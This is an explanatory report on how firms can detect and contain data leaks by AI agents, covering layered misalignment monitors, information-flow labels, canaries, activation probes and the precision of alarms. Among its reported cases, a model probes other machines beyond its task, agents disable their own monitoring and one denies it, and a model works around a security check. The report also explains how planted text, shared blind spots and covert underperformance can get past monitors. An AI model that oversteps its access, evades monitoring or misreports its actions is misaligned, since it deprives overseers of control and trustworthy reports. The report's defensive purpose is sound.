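OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers and a human response. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, which read signals inside the model. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 an investigative agent and layer 3 an automated investigation. The system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident grows.

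The order suggests that checks needing little compute cover most of the traffic, and those needing more examine what looks suspicious. A leak then reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. If each of the four layers passed on 90 per cent of the leaks it received, people would see about 66 per cent. The early layers therefore need low thresholds for flagging, since later layers can remove false alarms but cannot recover a leak that an earlier one missed. A firm that buys its model from a provider usually cannot inspect the model's internals and would have to start with the reviewer.

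OpenAI has published results for the monitor it added in July. It reran its long-running model with the new safeguards in a small set of settings where the model had previously misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and all the ones they missed were low severity. OpenAI did not report a detection rate or a false-positive rate, and it noted that the model might not repeat the same behaviour in a replay.

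How severe one of the missed actions seems depends on who judges it. The model noticed that a resource was missing and began logging in to other machines. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines, without a good reason. OpenAI classed this as minor, but an insider-threat team might open a case on an employee who did the same, because a failed attempt to enter a forbidden area is one of the clearer warning signs in its logs.

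### Why covert underperformance is a different problem

A firm might also want its monitor to catch covert underperformance, in which a model does worse work than it could without saying so. This is harder to detect than most data leaks.

A single session contains little evidence that a model is deliberately holding back on its tasks. Suppose a model fails 20 per cent of its tasks when it does its best and 25 per cent when it holds back. A failure is then only 1.25 times as likely when the model is holding back, and the difference becomes clear only across many matched tasks. A monitor might notice a false excuse for a failure, but only if it knew enough about the problem to recognise the excuse as false.

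A data leak requires a transfer out of the firm, such as an email or an upload. The firm can check the destination and hold the transfer until a monitor has reviewed it. Underperformance leaves no transfer to inspect, because the evidence is work that the model did not do. A monitor that misses underperformance may therefore still be good at catching leaks.

When a leak looks like ordinary work, detecting it is more like detecting that a model is holding back. If an agent adds other customers' details to a report it was supposed to send, the transfer and the recipient are both legitimate, so the monitor has to judge the report itself. It would have to judge the work of a model that was holding back in much the same way.

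### Mistakes that models share

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. An agent and a monitor with similar training may misunderstand the same document in the same way, so the monitor approves the agent's mistake.

Adding a second monitor helps only as far as its mistakes differ from those of the first. The share of leaks that both miss is:

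P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of leaks and their mistakes are unrelated, 4 per cent of leaks get past both. If the second monitor instead misses 70 per cent of the leaks that the first missed, 14 per cent get past both, and the firm has paid for a second monitor to get a small improvement.

In the Sentinel test, the full system combined Gemma 4 with fixed rules and other components, yet it detected the same attacks as Gemma 4 alone. Combining Gemma 4 with Qwen3 could have raised the number of attacks caught from 419 to as many as 500, or left it unchanged, depending on how many of Gemma 4's misses Qwen3 caught. Published detection rates for separate monitors do not show whether they miss the same attacks, so a firm has to test the combination.

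The usual reply is to use models from different developers. The trained Qwen monitor makes this more practical, because a firm can download such a model and run it on its own computers. The firm then does not have to send the activity record, which may contain customer data and passwords, to another company. But developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may still make the same mistakes.

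### Planted text and unreliable reasoning

A prompt injection may also work on a monitor that reads tool results. Xu and colleagues call the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse", a model's failure to separate its instructions from the data it is supposed to process. They describe it in agents, but a model-based monitor also receives both its instructions and the material it judges as text.

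Leaving out tool results, as AlignmentCheck does, greatly reduces this risk. A firm can keep more of the evidence by running two monitors, one with the results and one without, and acting on the higher score. If text planted in the results leads the first monitor to approve an email, the second monitor's score is unchanged. Running two monitors causes more false alarms, since either can trigger one. The firm should also give the monitors no tools, so that planted text could at worst produce a wrong score.

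Written reasoning has a similar problem because it may not reflect what the agent is doing, though it can be very useful when it does. In one of OpenAI's July cases, the long-running model wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was working around a security check. But ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

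A sensible rule is to let an agent's reasoning raise its suspicion score but never lower it. If the agent writes that it is hiding a transfer, the monitor should raise an alarm. If it writes that the recipient is an approved auditor, the monitor should check the register as if the agent had written nothing. Developers also have to be careful when they use the monitor's verdicts in training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning might learn to write more innocent reasoning and act the same way.

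### Nadella's nested black boxes

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader objection. Engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's output this way. A firm that uses one model to watch another can end up with what Nadella calls "nested black boxes", where an opaque model sits inside an opaque layer of software and is watched by another opaque model.

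Nadella says that firms should use models to test and verify each other, but objects to relying on models alone. Nadella wants the controls over what a model can access and do to sit outside the model, where the model cannot change them. For example, a fixed rule might block any email with more than 100 customer records unless the recipient is on an approved list. Planted text cannot create an exception to this rule, and an analyst can read the rule to find out why it blocked an email.

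A rule that restricts where data can go does not have to recognise anything suspicious, and it limits the damage from leaks that the monitor misses. The rules in the Sentinel result, which added nothing to what Gemma 4 detected, were different because they had to recognise attacks in messages. A rule about destinations still cannot judge whether a two-page report to an approved customer includes another customer's prices, so a firm needs a model or a person for that.

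Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence". One common technique is to chain the log entries together with hashes, the numbers that DLP tools also use to match documents:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Each log entry's hash depends on that entry and on the previous hash. If an agent alters an old entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match. An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm has to store copies of the latest hash somewhere the agent cannot reach. Even then, the firm cannot use the hashes to detect an action that was never logged.

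The essay contains no test results, and Microsoft sells both AI agents and the security software that controls them. But the essay's main argument does not depend on Microsoft's products. It is that a firm that can explain a decision only by asking another model has no independent way to find out that both were wrong.

### Who checks the monitor?

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer and test specific claims about its monitors. One claim is that the monitors cover every place where the developer uses its models internally. Another is that they would detect a rogue deployment, in which a model runs outside the developer's control. A third is that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which has announced a pilot of this kind with OpenAI, so the proposal also describes work that Apollo hopes to do.

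Testing coverage and capability separately makes sense because the overall detection rate is their product. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of leaks in the activity it covers, but covers only 70 per cent of an organisation's agent activity, catches 63 per cent overall if leaks are equally likely everywhere. A benchmark score measures only capability, which is the 90 per cent in this example.

According to the October publication, OpenAI also checks its own system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats monitoring as one source of evidence alongside fixed tests, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. OpenAI runs much of this itself, so outsiders have to trust its account of which failures were minor.

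An ordinary firm can have people read a random sample of the sessions that its monitor approved. This can uncover common failures, but it is slow at finding rare ones. Reading 3,000 approved sessions at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and if the auditors found no leak, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At a firm with 10,000 agent sessions a day, that would mean about ten missed leaks a day.

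The test with harmless marked files, suggested earlier for employees, also works for agents and provides more information for less work. Trusted staff could give agents 50 tasks that involve sending such files to an outside address the firm controls, without telling the analysts which tasks they are. If the monitor catches 45, its estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The estimate applies only to leaks like those tested, so the tasks should include mistakes, planted instructions and dishonest requests. The firm should repeat the test when it changes the agent or the monitor.

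## Can data be tracked and held back while an agent uses it?

A firm can track and hold back data while an agent uses it if the firm controls the software that runs the agent. That software can label each piece of data, apply the same label to whatever the agent writes from it, and block the result from going to anyone the label excludes. In published tests, such labels stopped every attack that relied on planted instructions, but the agents finished fewer tasks unless a person approved the blocked steps. Firms can also give agents less access, limit where they can send data, and plant fake secrets that reveal a leak.

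### A salary file, a web page and an email

An information-flow label is a tag that follows a piece of data and determines where the data may go. In most systems for agents, the label records whether the data comes from a trusted source and who may read it.

Suppose an HR manager asks an agent to compare the firm's salaries with market rates on a web page and email the findings to the finance director. The salary file is trusted, and only the HR manager and the finance director may read it. Anyone may read the web page, but an outsider wrote it, so it is untrusted. The page contains a planted instruction to email the salaries to an outside address.

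The software keeps one label for everything the agent has read so far. A single untrusted item makes the whole mixture untrusted, and only people who may read every item may read the mixture:

readers(mixture) = readers(file) ∩ readers(page)

| The agent has just read | Is the mixture trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Yes | Anyone |
| The salary file | Yes | HR manager, finance director |
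| The web page | No | HR manager, finance director |

The email tool requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. If the agent follows the planted instruction, the software blocks the email because the outside address is not on the list, so no model has to recognise the attack. The email to the finance director goes through.

The label also stays with the data when an agent rewrites it. A summary of the salary file keeps the file's restrictions, because the software treats everything the agent writes as if it could draw on anything the agent has read. A data loss prevention tool that matches wording, by contrast, can fail to recognise a file's contents once an agent summarises or translates them.

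### FIDES and CaMeL

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that works roughly this way. To keep the agent's label from becoming too restrictive, FIDES stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can tell the email tool to send the variable's contents without seeing them itself. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools reads the data, so an instruction planted there can distort the summary but can't make that model send anything.

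The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 simulated tasks. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 planted instructions, and FIDES with its rules switched on carried out none. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three for FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after checking by hand. They had also labeled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a firm would still have to label its own data correctly.

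The rules also stopped legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Same agent with label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

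CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data. Ordinary software then runs the program and calls the tools. Each value carries a record of its source and permitted readers, which the software checks before every call. An email that uses only the market rates would not inherit the salary file's restrictions.

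The drawback is that the plan cannot change in response to what the agent finds. CaMeL struggles with a request like "do the tasks in this email" because it has to write the program before the email has been read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems of this kind have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

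Researchers have since adapted both ideas to agents that use screens and browsers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance on a benchmark of computer tasks. It omits the rules on data because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check, so it limits the steps an agent can take but not where data goes. Misleading content on the screen can also still steer the agent to a harmful branch of its own plan.

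Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, instead labelled the individual parts of web pages and checked the labels before the agent typed or clicked. No attack succeeded on their 28 test websites. They had built the sites and knew the correct label for every part, but a firm using the open web would not know the correct labels.

### Approving what the labels block

Kolluri and colleagues argue that tests like these overstate how much labels limit an agent. The tests compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that nobody supervises, whereas real products often ask a person to approve risky actions. A fairer measure is how many tasks an agent can safely finish without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent of tasks on its own, FIDES finished 50.1 per cent, and PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues'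 own system, finished 59.1 per cent.

PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES by telling the model the rules, so it can take them into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user vouches for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, the agent then treats that instruction as trusted.

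*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems and also from Microsoft, extends labels to the shell, the command line through which agents run programs. It records which files and websites each command uses, checks network requests before they leave, and holds back changes to files until it has checked those too. It also stores labels with the files. Without stored labels, later commands would have to assume cautious ones, which could lead to needless blocks and approval requests. *SPA* (2026) extends labels across an agent's successive requests in a similar way.

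Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office tasks and 19 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes once it has read the planted text. For comparison, they used three sandboxes with fixed limits on files and websites:

| Protection | Tasks finished without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals | Tasks finished with a perfect approver | Approvals per finished task |
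|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox (allows everything) | 94.1% | 100% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% | 0 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 0% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

Without approvals, FLOWSH finished all 18 runs that used only trusted data, even when that data was confidential, but only 6 of the 27 runs (22 per cent) that combined untrusted and confidential data. With a perfect approver, it finished 21 of those 27. Office work often combines the two, as when an agent answers a customer's email, which is untrusted, using the firm's confidential records.

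Real approvers are not perfect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, and paid less attention as they received more requests. Most may have been harmless, so the figure does not measure how many mistakes users made. Asking less often should help, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with FLOWSH. FLOWSH made tasks take 17 to 34 per cent longer and used 17 to 55 per cent more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

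### When labels spread too far

Labels can block harmless work, such as the account manager's report. Suppose the firm's staff may read every customer record, and each customer may read only their own. If the agent opens 4,000 records to prepare one customer's report, only staff may read all of them, so the software blocks the agent from sending the report to the customer, even if it contains nothing about anyone else.

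Researchers call this label creep, and it happens because nobody can reliably trace which inputs influenced a model's output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that developers can currently only assume that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. If a model had read another customer's prices, this rule would stop its report whether or not the prices appeared in it.

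The design of a system affects how fast labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents, varying their number, connections and tools. Some features of the network correlated with the loss of useful work, with correlations as high as 0.96. The result comes from a simulator, but it suggests that a firm should plan which agent reads what before it adds labels. For the account manager's report, the simplest fix is to let the agent open only one customer's record.

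*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. These would let more harmless emails through, but the firm would rely on an estimate instead of a fixed rule.

### Leaks that labels allow

Labels also fail when they are missing. In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if nobody has labelled a tool, FIDES treats its data as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the connection to the payroll system, the agent could email salaries to anyone. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

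A more basic gap is that these systems trust the user. In PRUDENTIA and FLOWSH, an agent may send confidential data to someone who is not a permitted reader, as long as the agent has not read anything untrusted. The rationale is that the decision must then have come from the user, who may have a good reason to share the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls such an authorised release declassification.

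Under this exception, a dishonest HR manager could have the agent email the salary file to a private mailbox, as long as the agent had not opened the web page first. The exception would also let through emails from an honest agent that picked the wrong address or from a misaligned agent. Kim and colleagues point out that a firm can remove the exception, so that the rule on readers always applies. This would cover all four causes of a leak but block more legitimate work.

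FIDES does not track what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. For example, an agent might choose between two standard replies to a job applicant based on a figure in the salary file. Neither reply contains the figure, but the applicant can learn something about it from which reply they receive.

### Narrow permissions and allowed destinations

An agent cannot leak data it cannot reach. An agent given access to one customer's record for one task can expose only that record, whether through a planted instruction, a dishonest manager or a mistake. Anthropic applies the same principle in Cowork by keeping passwords outside the virtual machine, the sealed-off environment where Cowork runs code, so the code cannot leak them. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a mistake or an attacker could make an agent do anything a user could ask of it.

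An agent restricted this way cannot do work its administrators did not foresee. For example, an agent that can read only one customer's record cannot tell the account manager whether that customer pays more than similar ones. Somebody also has to decide what data each task needs, so broad access is easier to set up.

A list of allowed destinations instead limits where data can go, which helps when the agent's instructions look legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a set of ordinary-looking instructions, including one to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, safeguards that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes found no mismatch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections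 would have stopped the transfer.

The FLOWSH tests roughly show how much work such lists prevent. The standard sandbox allowed commonly used websites, and tasks failed mainly because it blocked others that they needed. The agent never completed a task that involved planning a week's work in this sandbox. The strict sandbox allowed commands to reach only sites that distribute software packages, and prevented them from changing files. In it, the agent finished about half as many office tasks as in the lax one, and 2 per cent of a separate set of command-line tasks instead of 78 per cent. The three attacks that succeeded against the standard sandbox overwrote a settings file and sent no data.

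A list can also allow too much. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its list, and a planted instruction could make Cowork send a user's files through them to an attacker's account. This appears to be the flaw reported in January. Anthropic now assumes that allowing an address allows every function available there, and it checks that requests come from the user's own session.

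Mail servers raise a similar problem, because an agent that can reach one can email anyone. A firm could also limit the recipients, but then the agent couldn't answer a new customer. Even read-only web access can leak data, because a page request can carry information to the site. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with this kind of access wrote to a public wiki.

Containment can also make an agent harder to watch. The virtual machine that confines Cowork's code keeps out the firm's endpoint security software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

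### Planting fake secrets

A canary is a planted fake secret or marked document whose appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. A firm might put fake database passwords among the real ones an agent can see. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so finding one in an outgoing message is strong evidence of a leak. Anthropic used a canary after its February exercise. Staff had posted the malicious instructions on Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marked string to show if an agent picked up the text.

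Chauhan and Revankar, in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for the chance of catching someone who steals one secret:

P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of fake secrets, m is the number of real ones, and β is the share of leaked fakes that the monitor misses. With 16 fakes, 4 real secrets and a miss rate of 5 per cent:

16 / (4 + 16) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

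The firm would catch about three thefts in four. Adding fakes brings diminishing returns, since catching 90 per cent of thefts would take 72 fakes, and no number of them could raise the rate above 95 per cent. Thieves who take more secrets are easier to catch. Someone who took two of the 20 secrets at random would trigger an alarm about 95 per cent of the time, if the monitor's misses are independent. The coding assistant that read all the settings on a computer in November would have picked up every canary among them.

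The formula assumes the thief cannot tell the fakes from the real secrets and so picks at random. Chauhan and Revankar generate fakes that imitate the character patterns of each type of credential. But if the agent knows which password opens the database, it can take that one, and the chance of detection falls to zero. Their prototype therefore supplies real credentials to the tools separately, so nothing the model reads identifies the working password.

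In their tests on public collections of attacks, searching the output for canaries caught only 30 per cent of attempts, though it raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. Canaries also work less well for ordinary business data. A fake customer in the database would reveal a stolen customer list, but it would also appear in the list the firm sends its auditor, so the firm would still need to check the recipient. A leaked report on one real customer would contain no canary.

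### Probing a model before it answers

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It can raise an alarm before the model writes a word, so it may work even when the model would disguise the secret in its answer. OpenAI uses such probes as the lowest layer of its monitoring.

Chauhan and Revankar's probe reads the last quarter of the model's layers at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the secrets and the request. They recorded normal values on 500 harmless prompts, then measured how far each new prompt was from normal in each layer:

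D = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)

Each z is a deviation score for one of the model's internal numbers, like the score for the engineer's downloads. A small neural network combines the layers' distances into a verdict.

In laboratory tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the harmless ones. On a broader mix of attacks, it caught 88 per cent with the same false-positive rate. It added about a millisecond of delay. LlamaGuard, a model that checks text, wrongly flagged 18 per cent of harmless prompts.

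These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew where the credentials were in each prompt. The largest model they probed had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model is likely to have. They also did not test whether a probe built for one model works on another.

### Adding up small leaks

The running total of leakage described earlier requires an estimate of how much each answer reveals. Chauhan and Revankar train another network to read the answer and pick the true secret from 17 candidates, 16 of which are decoys. If the network gives the true secret a probability p, the score in bits is:

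score = log₂ 17 + log₂ p

A blind guess (p = 1/17) scores 0 bits, a probability of one half scores about 3.1, and certainty scores about 4.1. The system blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits. A single turn cannot reach that limit, so other detectors have to catch an agent that reveals a whole password at once.

The researchers tested the method on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight attempts per conversation to extract a little of the secret. It caught 90 per cent of the conversations, typically around the ninth turn, with no false blocks. LlamaGuard, checking each turn separately, caught 12 per cent. The method missed conversations that leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit. A new conversation also resets the total unless the firm keeps it across sessions. The score can underestimate the leakage, so the 10-bit limit does not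 guarantee that less than 10 bits has escaped.

The full prototype caught 94 per cent of the single-turn attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent. A version without the probe, for models whose internals a firm cannot read, caught 71 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent.

The most serious gap for a firm worried about agents is that the prototype does not check tool-call arguments, such as an email's recipient and text. As tested, it would check an agent's replies to its user but not an email the agent sends to a stranger. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend applying the canary and leakage checks to the arguments before each call runs. They studied only credentials, so their results may not apply to customer records or designs.

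### Hidden marks in documents

In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz and colleagues hide an identifier in a document's text. The AI provider runs a filter that looks for the identifier and can block the document before a model reads it. One version marks existing documents with characters that look normal or are invisible. The other generates fake documents and also encodes the identifier in their word choice. The filter verifies each identifier cryptographically and produced no false positives in the tests.

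The filter recovered every identifier after ordinary handling, such as copying and pasting, and after automatic text clean-up. When the researchers tried to remove the marks, it still recovered 97 per cent of those in the fake documents. The marks in existing documents gave full coverage after ordinary handling and clean-up, but not after deliberate attempts to remove them. Combining the techniques badly could reduce the 97 per cent to zero. In a simulated attack by ransomware that used a language model to study stolen files, the filter blocked the upload before the program encrypted anything.

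The method depends on the AI provider running the filter. A firm whose approved agents send confidential documents to a provider all day would also need the filter to recognise permitted uses. The marks in existing documents are in the characters themselves, so a summary that the agent writes does not contain them. The filter could detect the salary file entering the model but could not detect the agent sending a summary of it to a competitor.

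### What a firm can use with a closed model

Most firms use closed models, which run on the provider's computers and whose internals customers cannot read. This rules out some methods and complicates others:

| Method | Catches or prevents | Misses | Main cost | Usable with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow labels | Data going to people who may not read it, even after rewriting | Mislabelled data, and trusted requests if the firm allows exceptions | Labelling, approvals and blocked tasks | Yes, if the firm controls the agent's software |
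| Narrow permissions | Leaks of data the agent does not need | Misuse of data it does need | Unforeseen tasks fail | Yes |
| Allowed destinations | Transfers to unlisted places | Leaks through listed services | New sites and contacts need approval | Yes |
| Canaries | Thefts that include a fake | Thefts of real data alone | Keeping the fakes convincing | Yes |
| Activation probes | Attempts to obtain credentials, even disguised ones | Other kinds of data, as far as anyone has tested | Building a probe for each model | No, unless the provider runs it |
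| Cumulative leakage | Secrets that leak over many turns | Short conversations and sudden leaks | Training the estimator and storing totals | Yes |
| Hidden marks | Marked documents sent to an AI service | Summaries and other routes out | Marking files and getting the provider to cooperate | Only if the provider runs the filter |

Labels work with closed models because the software around the model applies them. The FIDES, PRUDENTIA and FLOWSH tests all used OpenAI's closed models. Closed products are harder to label. A firm can add labels to agents it builds, but it usually cannot change how a purchased assistant such as Copilot or Cowork handles data internally. The firm can still limit what the assistant's account can access, restrict the network and plant canaries in its files, but it depends on the vendor for labels inside the product.

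## How accurate must a monitor be to be usable?

A monitor is usable if analysts have time to check its alarms and enough of the alarms are real for them to keep checking. Since nearly everything agents do is harmless, usability depends mostly on how rarely the monitor flags harmless work. A firm with a million agent sessions a day would need a monitor that wrongly flags no more than about one in 10,000. A monitor that wrongly flags one in 100 may do well in a test but still raise about a thousand false alarms for every leak it catches.

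### Working out precision

A monitor's detection rate, d, is the share of leaks it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless sessions it flags. An analyst investigating an alarm cares more about precision, the share of alarms that are real leaks. Precision depends on d, f and the base rate, b, which is the share of all sessions that contain a leak.

Bayes' rule connects these quantities:

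P(leak | alarm) = P(alarm | leak) × P(leak) / P(alarm)

The left side, the probability of a leak given an alarm, is the precision. On the right, P(alarm | leak) is d and P(leak) is b. An alarm comes either from a leak, with probability bd, or from a harmless session, with probability (1 − b)f. Adding the two gives P(alarm), so:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this formula to computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare break-ins are. The paper's hypothetical small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

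The table below shows the same calculation for agents, with invented figures. A firm runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them contain leaks, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of leaks. An analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,668 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
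| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% | 18 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 49% | 3 |

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the firm would need more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days, and at 0.01 per cent it would need two or three. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would catch one more leak every two days and hardly change the figures in the table. The laboratory probe with a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent would raise 15,000 false alarms a day, even if it checked each session only once.

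A smaller firm with the same share of leaks has fewer alarms to check, but the monitor's precision is the same. With 10,000 sessions a day, the firm would have one leak every ten days. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms a day, which would take 17 hours to check. A rate of 0.01 per cent would produce about one a day.

A detector's precision can be much lower in use than in a test if failures are rarer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a failure detector with a precision of about 97 per cent on a set of agent tasks in which 87 per cent of the runs had failed. By the paper's calculation, precision would fall to 25 per cent if one run in 20 failed, and to 6 per cent if one in 100 did. Leaks are probably much rarer than one run in 100. Precision is already low in ordinary security work. *AI-Driven Security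 Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation, where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

### How people respond to false alarms

The hours in the table are based on the assumption that an analyst who opens a real alarm recognises the leak. Axelsson doubted that people would keep paying attention. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. At the time, nobody had run such an experiment in computer security.

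A more recent experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), supports the concern. In it, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

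Anthropic sells the product that includes this classifier. The testers were not security analysts and had no data of their own to lose, so trained staff might do better. But the decline within sessions suggests that adding alarms can make people notice fewer leaks.

### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

A firm can reduce false alarms by running a second check on whatever the first one flags. An alarm reaches an analyst only if both checks flag the session, so the rates multiply:

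overall detection rate = d₁ × d₂

overall false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here d₂ and f₂ describe the second check's results on sessions that the first has flagged. With the 95 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-positive rate from the table, the first check flags 9.5 leaks and about 10,000 harmless sessions a day. If the second check keeps 90 per cent of those leaks and 1 per cent of the harmless sessions, analysts receive about 8.6 leaks and 100 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.09 per cent to 8 per cent, but the two checks together miss roughly one more leak a day than the first alone.

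The gain is much smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. If an audit export triggers the first check because it resembles theft, it may trigger the second too. If the second check keeps half of the false alarms, analysts still receive 5,000 a day, precision is only 0.17 per cent, and reviewing the alerts takes about 835 hours a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a real system of this kind. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block when in doubt. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the false-positive rate fell from 8.5 per cent after the first stage to 0.4 per cent after both. The share of synthetic exfiltration attempts the system missed rose from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent.

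Although both stages read the same material, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, the second removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, probably because the first deliberately flags so much and the second has time to reason. The full system missed 17 per cent of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A third check on the same messages might well make the same mistake.

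Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found no gain from a second check. One agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, and a probe read the second agent's internal signals before each reply. At a strict threshold that stopped only about one in 20 of the sessions in which the agent kept the secret, the probe caught 10 of 38 leaks. When Raghav also required a text-based check to agree, the best combination caught 9. The text check missed most leaks at such a strict threshold, so requiring agreement discarded some that the probe had caught. Raghav recommends a second reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted reply.

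### Computing cost and delay

Computing is cheap compared with analysts' time, at least when a small model reads each session once. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the model's price as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, for inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same. If an average session has 20,000 tokens and the monitor writes 500, each check costs about $0.002, and a million checks a day cost about $2,250.

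Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, costs 40 times as much. Using it on every session would cost $90,000 a day, but using it only on the roughly 10,000 sessions that the first check flags would cost about $900 a day. If this second check removed 99 per cent of the false alarms, it would save about 1,650 analyst hours a day.

Checking every tool call costs more than checking once at the end because the monitor rereads the record each time. In a session with 50 calls, it would read about 25 times as much text. Providers reduce this cost by charging less for text they have recently processed. Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal price for such text.

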